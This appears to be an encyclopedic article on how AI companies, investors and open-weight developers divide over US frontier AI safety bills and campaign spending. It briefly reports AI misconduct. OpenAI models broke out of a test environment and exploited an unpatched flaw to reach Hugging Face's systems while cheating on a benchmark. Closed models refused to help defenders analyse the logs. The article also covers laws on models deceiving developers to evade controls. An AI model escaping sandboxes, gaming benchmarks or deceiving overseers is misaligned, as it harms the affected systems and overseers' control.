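# Divisions within the technology industry over AI safety regulation

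## The parties, the bills and the ways a company takes a side

Technology companies, their investors and their employees disagree about laws meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. These laws concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and large-scale harms such as a model giving expert help in making a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack that no person directs, or escaping its developer's control. Some companies have endorsed bills that others have lobbied against, and some of the industry's wealthiest investors and executives have paid for campaigns against the legislators who wrote the bills. Most of the dispute has taken place in the United States since 2023, first in state legislatures and later in Congress and in elections.

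### Who the parties are

Five groups take part, and each earns its money differently.

Venture investors buy shares in young companies and profit if those companies grow. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is one of the largest investors in AI. Y Combinator invests earlier, giving start-ups seed money and training in return for a small share of each. Most of the companies these investors back build products on other firms' models or train small models of their own, so the investors worry about rules that might reach small developers. Andreessen Horowitz has a second interest because it also holds a large stake in OpenAI, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported.

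Frontier labs train frontier models and sell access to them, charging individuals by subscription and businesses by usage. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic (which former OpenAI employees founded) and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. The safety bills bind these firms directly. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign-finance law, put the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026.

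AI is one of several businesses for the large platforms. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and Microsoft earns most of its revenue from software and cloud computing. Google also trains frontier models through its subsidiary Google DeepMind, so a bill aimed at labs applies to it too.

Nvidia designs the chips that most of the others use to train and run their models. Limits on chip exports, which Anthropic lobbies to tighten, affect Nvidia directly, while a rule about safety plans affects it only through its customers' demand for chips.

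The last group develops or defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Hugging Face operates the main website for sharing such models and sells hosting and business tools. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gets most of its income from search engines that pay for placement in the browser. Meta belonged to this group while it published the weights of its leading models. A developer cannot recall published weights or see what others do with them, so any duty to monitor a model or shut it down is hard to meet.

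### What a safety bill can require

The lightest duty is to publish a safety plan. California imposed it in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a document explaining how they identify and respond to dangerous capabilities and how they protect model weights from theft. The law covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

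SB 53 is a transparency law. It sets the topics a developer's plan must cover, and the developer decides what to promise on each. But the developer must then follow its plan, and the state can fine it for making a materially false statement about whether it has done so.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. One listed incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The public sees only a yearly anonymized summary of the reports. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires developers to publish their safeguards and report incidents.

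A compliance audit adds an outside check that the company followed its plan and the law. Illinois became the first state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the duty starts in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor must know frontier-model safety and have no financial conflict, and that the public gets a summary and a redacted report. California legislators had earlier written a yearly audit, starting in 2030, into SB 53 and then struck it out, according to the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

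A company can pass an audit by following a weak plan. Independent evaluation goes further because outsiders assess how dangerous the model is, regardless of the plan. SB 53 does not require independent evaluation. It requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and a developer that used none could comply by disclosing that.

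Liability makes a developer pay the people its model harms, whereas the fines in SB 53 punish a breach of the statute and go to the state. Liability's place on the ladder is debatable. It forbids nothing in advance, but no one can know the maximum damages beforehand, and some firms may fear that uncertainty more than any test. A liability shield protects a developer from certain lawsuits if it meets set conditions. A bill that pairs new safety duties with a shield can therefore leave a developer better off than no bill.

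The heaviest duty is to wait for permission, under a law that lets a government block a release. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared what five companies had published on this and found them far apart:

| Company | Position on government power over releases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency able to test models and block dangerous ones |
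| Microsoft | Licenses for deploying models and for the data centers that train them (a 2023 proposal) |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing center, with no stated view on whether it could halt a release |
| Meta | No review before release; early government access to models still in training |

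Four of the five could truthfully call themselves supporters of federal AI regulation, but the label means little unless they specify which duties they support.

### Preemption, and why the states moved first

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Both are called preemption. In AI policy, the term covers two different proposals. Congress could replace state safety standards with a national one, or it could block state laws without replacing them. The failed moratorium proposal of 2025, which would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years, was close to the second kind.

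States acted first largely because Congress did not act. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, so in practice they need support from both parties, while a single party controls the legislature and governorship in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, saw "little energy" going into writing federal standards before that year's elections, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). Newsom gave the same reason when he signed SB 53, defending California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" in a statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

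Companies that favor preemption argue that fifty states will produce a patchwork of conflicting rules, which large firms can afford to follow and small ones cannot. There is little evidence of this so far in frontier safety, where California, New York and Illinois have passed closely matching laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's note, concludes that the three amount to a de facto national standard. The argument is stronger for the many other state AI laws, which cover hiring, privacy and consumer protection. Critics reply, as the progressive outlet Courier Newsroom reports, that those laws are the only working safeguard while Congress delays. SB 53 and the Illinois act themselves override local rules on frontier safety. SB 53 also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule, if California has approved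 that rule as roughly as strict or stricter.

In June 2026 the Los Angeles Times wrote that, of the two leading labs, OpenAI supported only federal regulation and Anthropic backed the state laws. Pielemeier and colleagues recorded more qualified positions in November. By then OpenAI described state laws as a bridge to a national standard, and Anthropic would accept preemption, but only by a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal.

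### How a company takes a side

A company endorses a bill publicly, usually in a letter or blog post. "Support if amended", a formal position in California's legislature, is harder to interpret. It may be a sincere offer or polite opposition, depending on how much of the bill the amendments would remove. Anthropic took this position on SB 1047 before settling on a guarded letter that stopped short of endorsement. A company can also stay neutral or silent, or send a letter of opposition with reasons that others can check.

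A company can also leave lobbying to a trade association, which acts in its own name for many members. An association's letter does not show which members asked for it and which objected. Trade associations may lobby without limit and may also campaign if campaigning is not their main activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). They rarely have to name their donors.

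Companies can also take a side by giving money, and the rules depend on the recipient's legal form. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on elections, according to *Registering as a Super PAC* by the FEC, the agency that oversees federal campaign finance. It may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must name its donors. The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets a social-welfare nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, make lobbying its main activity, but not campaigning. Such a nonprofit can generally keep its donors secret.

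A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose filings then show only the nonprofit's name. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards, had passed super PACs at least $5.5 million this way, from donors outsiders cannot identify, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Its rival Leading the Future is a super PAC and names its donors, but it also funds a nonprofit that doesn't name its own.

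Reporters confuse super PACs with nonprofits. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) described a $20 million gift that went to Public First Action, the nonprofit. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and stated that neither gift may be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). That restriction is real but weaker than it sounds, because money for education and lobbying frees other donors' money for advertisements. Companies can also give to parties where state law allows it. Anthropic gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout work in California days before the November 2026 election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which drew on a New York Post report.

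Executives and employees give as private citizens, and those gifts are the easiest to misattribute because federal filings list each donor's employer. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported a personal gift from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the Public First super PAC, along with $5,000 "from Anthropic rival OpenAI." The $5,000 almost certainly came from an OpenAI employee. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published six weeks earlier, said the company had never given to a super PAC, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) lists OpenAI employees among the donors.

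By mid-2026, people at OpenAI were funding opposing sides of the fight over AI regulation. The company itself called for "thoughtful regulation" and gave no money to campaigns. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. Seven employees had given more than $215,000 to another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, whose founders set it up partly to counter Brockman's side (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

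These acts are distinct but related. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among those who advised on creating Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A donation from a company's president or advice from its policy chief is better evidence of its leadership's position than a donation from a researcher, even when all three act in a personal capacity.

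### The cases in order of date

- **May 2023:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks the US Senate to license powerful AI models.
- **From late 2023:** Venture investors and open-weight developers make their case against regulating model development.
- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **July 2025:** The Senate strikes the moratorium from a budget bill.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches.
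- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **From October 2025:** Anthropic and Trump administration officials quarrel in public.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic announces its first gift to Public First Action.
- **2026:** Illinois legislators consider a liability shield.
- **2026:** Massachusetts and California legislators take up outside evaluation of models.
- **2026:** Anthropic drafts a federal bill.
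- **June 2026:** Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, loses a congressional primary in New York.
- **July 2026:** Pritzker signs SB 315; OpenAI employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance become public.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for slower frontier development.
- **November 2026:** Candidates with backing from the rival networks face voters in the midterm elections.

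## The case made by venture investors and open-weight developers

When Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license powerful AI models, some of the strongest objections came from inside the industry. Venture investors suspected that large companies wanted licenses to shut out small ones. Developers of open-weight models feared that they would no longer be allowed to publish models at all. The two groups have mostly been allies since, though a law that satisfies one can leave the other worse off.

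### The investors' case

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, explained investors' suspicion of AI regulation in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s, between "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, and "bootleggers", who stood to get rich by selling it illegally. Andreessen argued that people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, companies that want rules to keep out competitors are the bootleggers, and the bootleggers usually win. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and said the same banks had since grown much larger.

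Marc Andreessen repeated the charge on his firm's podcast that summer, saying that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" against start-ups and open-source developers. The firm declined to say which companies he meant, according to Confino's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (2023). Andreessen was on Meta's board at the time.

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) argues that AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down causes deaths that he calls "a form of murder." He lists the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe, among his enemies and blames it for holding back nuclear power. His argument is strongest against a pause or a licensing queue, which would keep useful models off the market, and weak against a duty to publish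 a safety plan, which delays almost nothing. It also depends on the risk of catastrophe being negligible, which Andreessen believes. In a June 2023 essay, he dismissed the fear that AI will decide to kill people as a category error.

Andreessen Horowitz turned this case into a political program in July 2024. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) argues that bad government policy is the greatest threat to start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech," and that established companies use regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them." Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who help start-ups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) points out that the firm had already put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into one that campaigns for the cryptocurrency industry.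 This spending is evidence of the firm's priorities in 2024, but it doesn't rebut the claim that compliance costs hurt small AI developers.

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at a16z, advised legislators to punish people who do harm with AI and leave the building of models alone. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that new rules weaken start-ups more than large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to them. Some start-ups have no lawyer on staff, according to a16z's recommendations for the federal government's AI action plan. Perault argues that weakening start-ups leaves consumers with fewer products to choose from and no extra protection, because fraud is a crime whether or not the culprit used AI. He compares a model to a hammer, since the law punishes someone who hits a person with one but doesn't dictate how to make hammers.

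The hammer is a convenient example because governments do regulate how companies design other products, such as aircraft, cars and medicines, since a defect in these can kill many people before any court hears a case. Punishing misuse also requires a person who misused something, so it does little about a model that escapes its developer's control. Nor does it do much about an attack so destructive that no culprit could compensate the victims. Frontier safety bills address these harms. Perault's rule works much better for the harms he cites, which are fraud, civil-rights violations and intimate images shared without consent.

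### Why the investors distrust thresholds

Legislators usually respond to the cost argument by exempting small developers, which requires setting a threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 applied some duties to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. The investors reply that any such threshold will eventually cover firms that legislators did not intend to regulate. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument against California's SB 1047 in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024).

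A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations covers more firms as chips get cheaper, because more developers can afford that much computing. But as training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so the threshold misses more of the models that legislators worry about. This is a reason to think the law too narrow. Midha cites both trends as reasons why the threshold would "quickly expand," although only cheaper computing has that effect.

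In a conversation that a16z published between Perault and Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner, one of them calls any fixed number in a law "a time bomb." If so, the threshold of 10^26 operations should still take fairly long to become a problem. By the firm's own figure, Nvidia's H100 chip performs about four quadrillion operations a second, so a single chip would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold. A developer would still need thousands of these chips running for months to cross it.

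The firm has a better case against thresholds based on training cost. Appenzeller and Perault's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025) argues that these are difficult to apply because several companies often contribute to one model. One trains a base model on a very large dataset, another refines it on worked examples, and a third may improve it with feedback on its answers. The paper's example is a model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama on about a million samples of reasoning. The final training run probably cost under $1,000. Producing the samples very likely cost millions, and all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research behind the model cost closer to $1 billion. Whether the model crosses a $100 million threshold depends on which of these costs count.

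Appenzeller and Perault would base the threshold on revenue instead, since a company with large sales can afford lawyers. They thought the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal was far too low and the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal was workable. In 2025, the Texas threshold would have covered Google, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz holds a stake in OpenAI. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a $500 million revenue threshold that exempts nearly all start-ups but still covers the leading labs.

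### The case for open weights

Open-weight developers worry less about legal fees than about whether they will be allowed to publish their models. Mozilla released its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* at the end of October 2023, and more than 1,800 people eventually signed it. The statement acknowledges that people can abuse openly available models but says the same is true of proprietary ones. It argues that publishing models lets independent researchers study the risks, helps regulators build tools for monitoring large systems, and lets new developers enter the field. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst" and warns that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

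Midha and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral signed the statement. So did Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the journalist Maria Ressa, who are better known for criticizing technology companies than for defending them. The signers acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so the statement is evidence of broad support for openness but very little agreement on law.

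On December 5, 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 other organizations, including AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, NASA and many universities. Its program was mostly technical, and members planned to develop safety benchmarks, assemble a catalog of vetted safety tools and build open models. They also promised to inform legislators about "precision regulation," IBM's phrase for rules aimed at particular uses of AI, which is close to Perault's position. Weiss's *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (2023), published in Fortune, presented the alliance as a challenge to the dominant AI firms. The list of absentees in Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* supports that reading, since it includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Cohere.

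Two prominent researchers defended open-source AI by accusing others of working against it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in posts in March 2024 that some people were "heavily lobbying governments around the world" to ban or limit open-source AI, with some invoking national security and others "the fantasy of existential risk." Confino's *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (2024) quotes the posts. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, later made the same charge against Anthropic.

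The charge describes a plausible motive, since a license for powerful models would favor companies that could afford to obtain one. But the motive doesn't determine whether the danger is real, as Andreessen conceded in his June 2023 essay, and the accusers have motives too. LeCun's employer was giving models away while competing with companies that charged for theirs. It is more useful to look at whom a particular bill burdens. The charge could fit a licensing law well, but it fits SB 53 badly for start-ups, because that law's main duties apply only to the large labs. A large company that publishes its weights might still have grounds for complaint, depending on what the law requires of it.

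### Why some duties fall harder on published weights

When a company keeps a model's weights private, every request goes through computers it controls. It can record requests, refuse some of them, close a customer's account, correct the model or switch it off. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

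Releasing a model's weights makes some ordinary safety duties hard to meet and others impossible. The developer can't watch for misuse because it doesn't see users' requests, and if ordered to shut the model down, it can delete only its own copy while all the others keep working. Safeguards are also easy to undo, because the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights that users are free to retrain. Retraining costs little compared with building a model from scratch. DeepSeek's final run on Llama, for example, cost under $1,000.

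Midha objected that SB 1047, as it stood in June 2024, would make developers liable for harm done with versions of their models that other people had altered. He compared this to blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car that the driver had modified. A closed developer might face the same formal liability, but it can limit its exposure by monitoring its customers. A duty to publish a safety plan would not put open-weight developers at this disadvantage, since writing one costs them no more than it costs anyone else.

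Supporters of regulation accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A closed developer can still act on a danger it discovers after release, but nobody can once the weights are published, so any check has to come first. On this view, the fact that open-weight developers can't comply with a shutdown rule is a reason to test their models more carefully in advance.

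The argument for such a check applies only to open models capable of severe damage, and most published models are far less capable than that. The main disagreement is over who decides when a model is close to that level, and on what evidence.

### Khosla against Andreessen

Investors have argued among themselves over open-source AI. In March 2024, after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission, Vinod Khosla posted a message of support for the company. His firm, Khosla Ventures, had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019. Marc Andreessen replied by accusing him of "lobbying to ban open source." Khosla answered, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He wrote that AI mattered even more to national security than the atomic bomb had, and that the United States was in an economic war with China that it had to win.

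Andreessen wrote that if AI labs were like the Manhattan Project, they would have security vetting, constant surveillance and armed guards. He described their actual security as full of holes and assumed that China was downloading their research every night. He called the comparison absurd because "AI isn't nukes, it's math," and said that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to work on it.

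His point about theft damages Khosla's position, since keeping weights private protects nobody if a rival state can steal them. But it is a better argument for security rules than for publication, and Khosla treated it as one, agreeing that the most advanced AI should have government help with cybersecurity and that this protection should be compulsory. Khosla also opposed slowing development down. As Confino noted, neither side wanted a complete ban on open or closed research. They disagreed about whether to publish the most advanced models. Khosla's view suited a company he part-owned.

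### Where investors and open-weight groups part

Exempting companies with low revenue would address most of the investors' complaint about cost, but it would not help a large company that publishes weights, or the start-ups that would lose out if that company stopped. A rule that developers must be able to shut down every copy of a model would hardly affect a start-up selling access to a closed model, but it would amount to a ban on publishing for open-weight developers of any size. The investors also defend open models, which the companies they fund can build on cheaply. Perault and McCune's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (2025) includes keeping open source open among its aims.

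The groups disagree more about whether there should be new law at all. Midha wants "zero liability at the model layer." According to its blog, Mozilla told a Senate forum on AI that the response should include binding rules, with openness among their principles. The Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* asks for enforceable regulation and rejects self-regulation. In March 2024, Mozilla joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, in a letter urging the federal government to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024), a narrower request than anything in the Little Tech agenda.

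A transparency law that exempts small firms divides investors and open-weight developers. Someone with Mozilla's views can welcome it because it makes large developers disclose more and leaves them free to publish weights. An investor concerned only with start-ups' costs could accept it too. But it conflicts with Perault's principle that the law should not regulate how companies develop models, whatever their size.

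### The July 2026 letter

By 2026 many of the companies missing from the AI Alliance had at least formally endorsed open weights. On July 24 a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft called on policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reported 25 original signatories. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. By August 3 more than 270 organizations had signed, including Meta, Amazon, SpaceX, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Khosla Ventures is not on the list either, but neither are most venture firms.

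The Trump administration was then debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, which had improved quickly and become popular. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to keep the US from banning or limiting open weights in the name of safety. The signers ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

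They concede more about safety than the investors did in 2023. They describe the risks of open weights as "real and distinct" and accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They reject prohibition but don't say whether a compulsory test before release would count as a premature restriction, which is what most of the current argument is about.

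Both sides could cite an incident from that same month. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited a software flaw that nobody had yet fixed, and got into Hugging Face's live systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models they could run themselves, Axios reported. The incident is good evidence that closed models can be dangerous and that defenders sometimes need open ones. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, because his argument concerns models that nobody can take back, and OpenAI still held the weights of these models. Closed developers could also fix the refusals by giving verified defenders more access.

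Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments, also signed. It had its own reasons to resist dependence on a few American suppliers. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had argued in June that G7 leaders faced a choice between "sovereign AI" and "digital serfdom" (*Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, 2026).

Axios suggested that a company's source of revenue helps predict where it stands on open weights. Nvidia gains from every additional model that uses its chips, while labs that sell closed models could lose pricing power if free ones are good enough. This explanation fits Nvidia well but fits the labs less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic make money in much the same way and only OpenAI signed. However, signing did not commit any company to publishing weights or taking a position on any bill.

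## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's Legislature passed frontier AI safety bills in 2024 and 2025 that affected the same companies, both written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. SB 1047, the 2024 bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires them to publish what they do about that risk. Companies that disliked the particular duties in SB 1047 had much less reason to object to SB 53, while those that thought California should not regulate frontier AI at all had nearly as much reason as before.

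### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to "covered models," which took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if this training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could reset the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

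Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The developer assessed that risk itself and didn't need an agency's approval to release the model, but the state could sue over a bad assessment.

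The final bill's shutdown duty covered training and any copies the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so it did not ban open weights by requiring developers to shut down copies they could not control. But developers also owed reasonable care over many modified versions of their models, including some made by other companies, and this duty was a greater burden for those who published weights.

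"Reasonable care" is the standard courts already apply in negligence cases. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, or asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

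The bill would also have required developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit from 2026 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. A company like Google, which trains models and also rents out computing, would have had both sets of duties. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's audit rules and safety guidance.

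### Anthropic's two letters and the August amendments

The version that legislators debated in July 2024 was stricter. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) took a "support if amended" position in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, saying it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the committee made a long list of changes.

Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sets standards for safety plans and sues companies that fall short before any harm occurs. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so a state agency might set the wrong standards. Anthropic's own safety policy had taken months to draft, and the first product launch under it had still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed that developers publish safety plans whose content the state would not prescribe. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, the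 state would punish developers only for lacking a plan, failing to follow it, or being dishonest about it. If a catastrophe happened and a weak plan had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic called this last element the core of its proposal. Perault compared a model to a hammer, while Anthropic compared it to a laptop and reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that courts rightly don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because the maker can't prevent this. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that it has a duty to try to prevent such misuse.

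The committee amended the bill in mid-August, and Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The final text bears him out on several requests:

- It abolished a proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have written safety standards.
- It made the quality of a developer's plan relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care.
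- It removed references to perjury, and a section on uniform pricing that had little to do with catastrophe.
- It tied the main penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat.

Anthropic did not get some other changes it wanted. The bill kept the identity checks for computing customers, whistleblower protection for contractors, and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. The Government Operations Agency inherited some of the abolished division's powers, including authority to issue binding rules for audits.

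On August 21 Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but was not certain. It particularly valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, since nothing then stopped them from misleading the public. It worried that the Attorney General might overreach with injunctions and that audits might stray from the core safety questions.

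In its letter, Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. In July it had promised support only if the committee made every change it requested, and the committee did not make them all. Anthropic was therefore not an opponent of the bill, though calling it a supporter would overstate its position.

### Companies that asked for changes

Google's registered position was "oppose unless amended" and Meta's was "concerns," according to a legislative analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. IBM opposed the bill outright. These positions predated the August amendments, and neither Google nor Meta announced support afterward.

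In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, said the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist," because no one had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests it required. He also said it placed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open source. The final text did not contain such a ban, but Sherman had complained about burdens. The lack of settled tests was a real difficulty, which Anthropic had also raised, concluding that the state should leave the content of safety plans to developers for the time being.

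Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 8. (EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that publishes open models.) They supported the goal of responsible development but said the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. The AI Alliance, the coalition that IBM and Meta had launched, objected more strongly while Newsom was considering a veto, saying the bill placed "undue burdens" on open-source development and would leave start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems.

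### Companies that wanted no state bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter dated August 21, the same day as Anthropic's. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it affects national security and competition with China. OpenAI (2024) added that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive companies out of California. It saw a role for states in matters such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and the building of data centers.

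The letter barely discusses what the bill's duties would cost OpenAI or whether they would work, and it proposes no amendments. OpenAI could not easily have proposed any, because it objected to the state acting at all. In support, it cited President Biden's executive order, voluntary commitments to the White House, and pending bills in Congress. It also cited California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be the better regulator, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

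Andreessen Horowitz had sent Wiener a 14-page letter on August 2, before the amendments. Its argument that the bill's thresholds would catch start-ups is weak (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm claimed that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But its examples, which include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, reached that figure in their original training, and the threshold applied to further training of a model already covered. The firm also noted that several of its start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models. Raising that much is different from spending it on a single model, though a few such companies might well have reached the threshold in time.

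Some of its other criticisms were better founded, and the final bill addressed many of them. Developers no longer had to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. The bill exempted safety plans and audit reports from public-records requests. It also limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, removed model deletion as an explicit remedy, and replaced the vague phrase "reasonable assurance" with the familiar "reasonable care."

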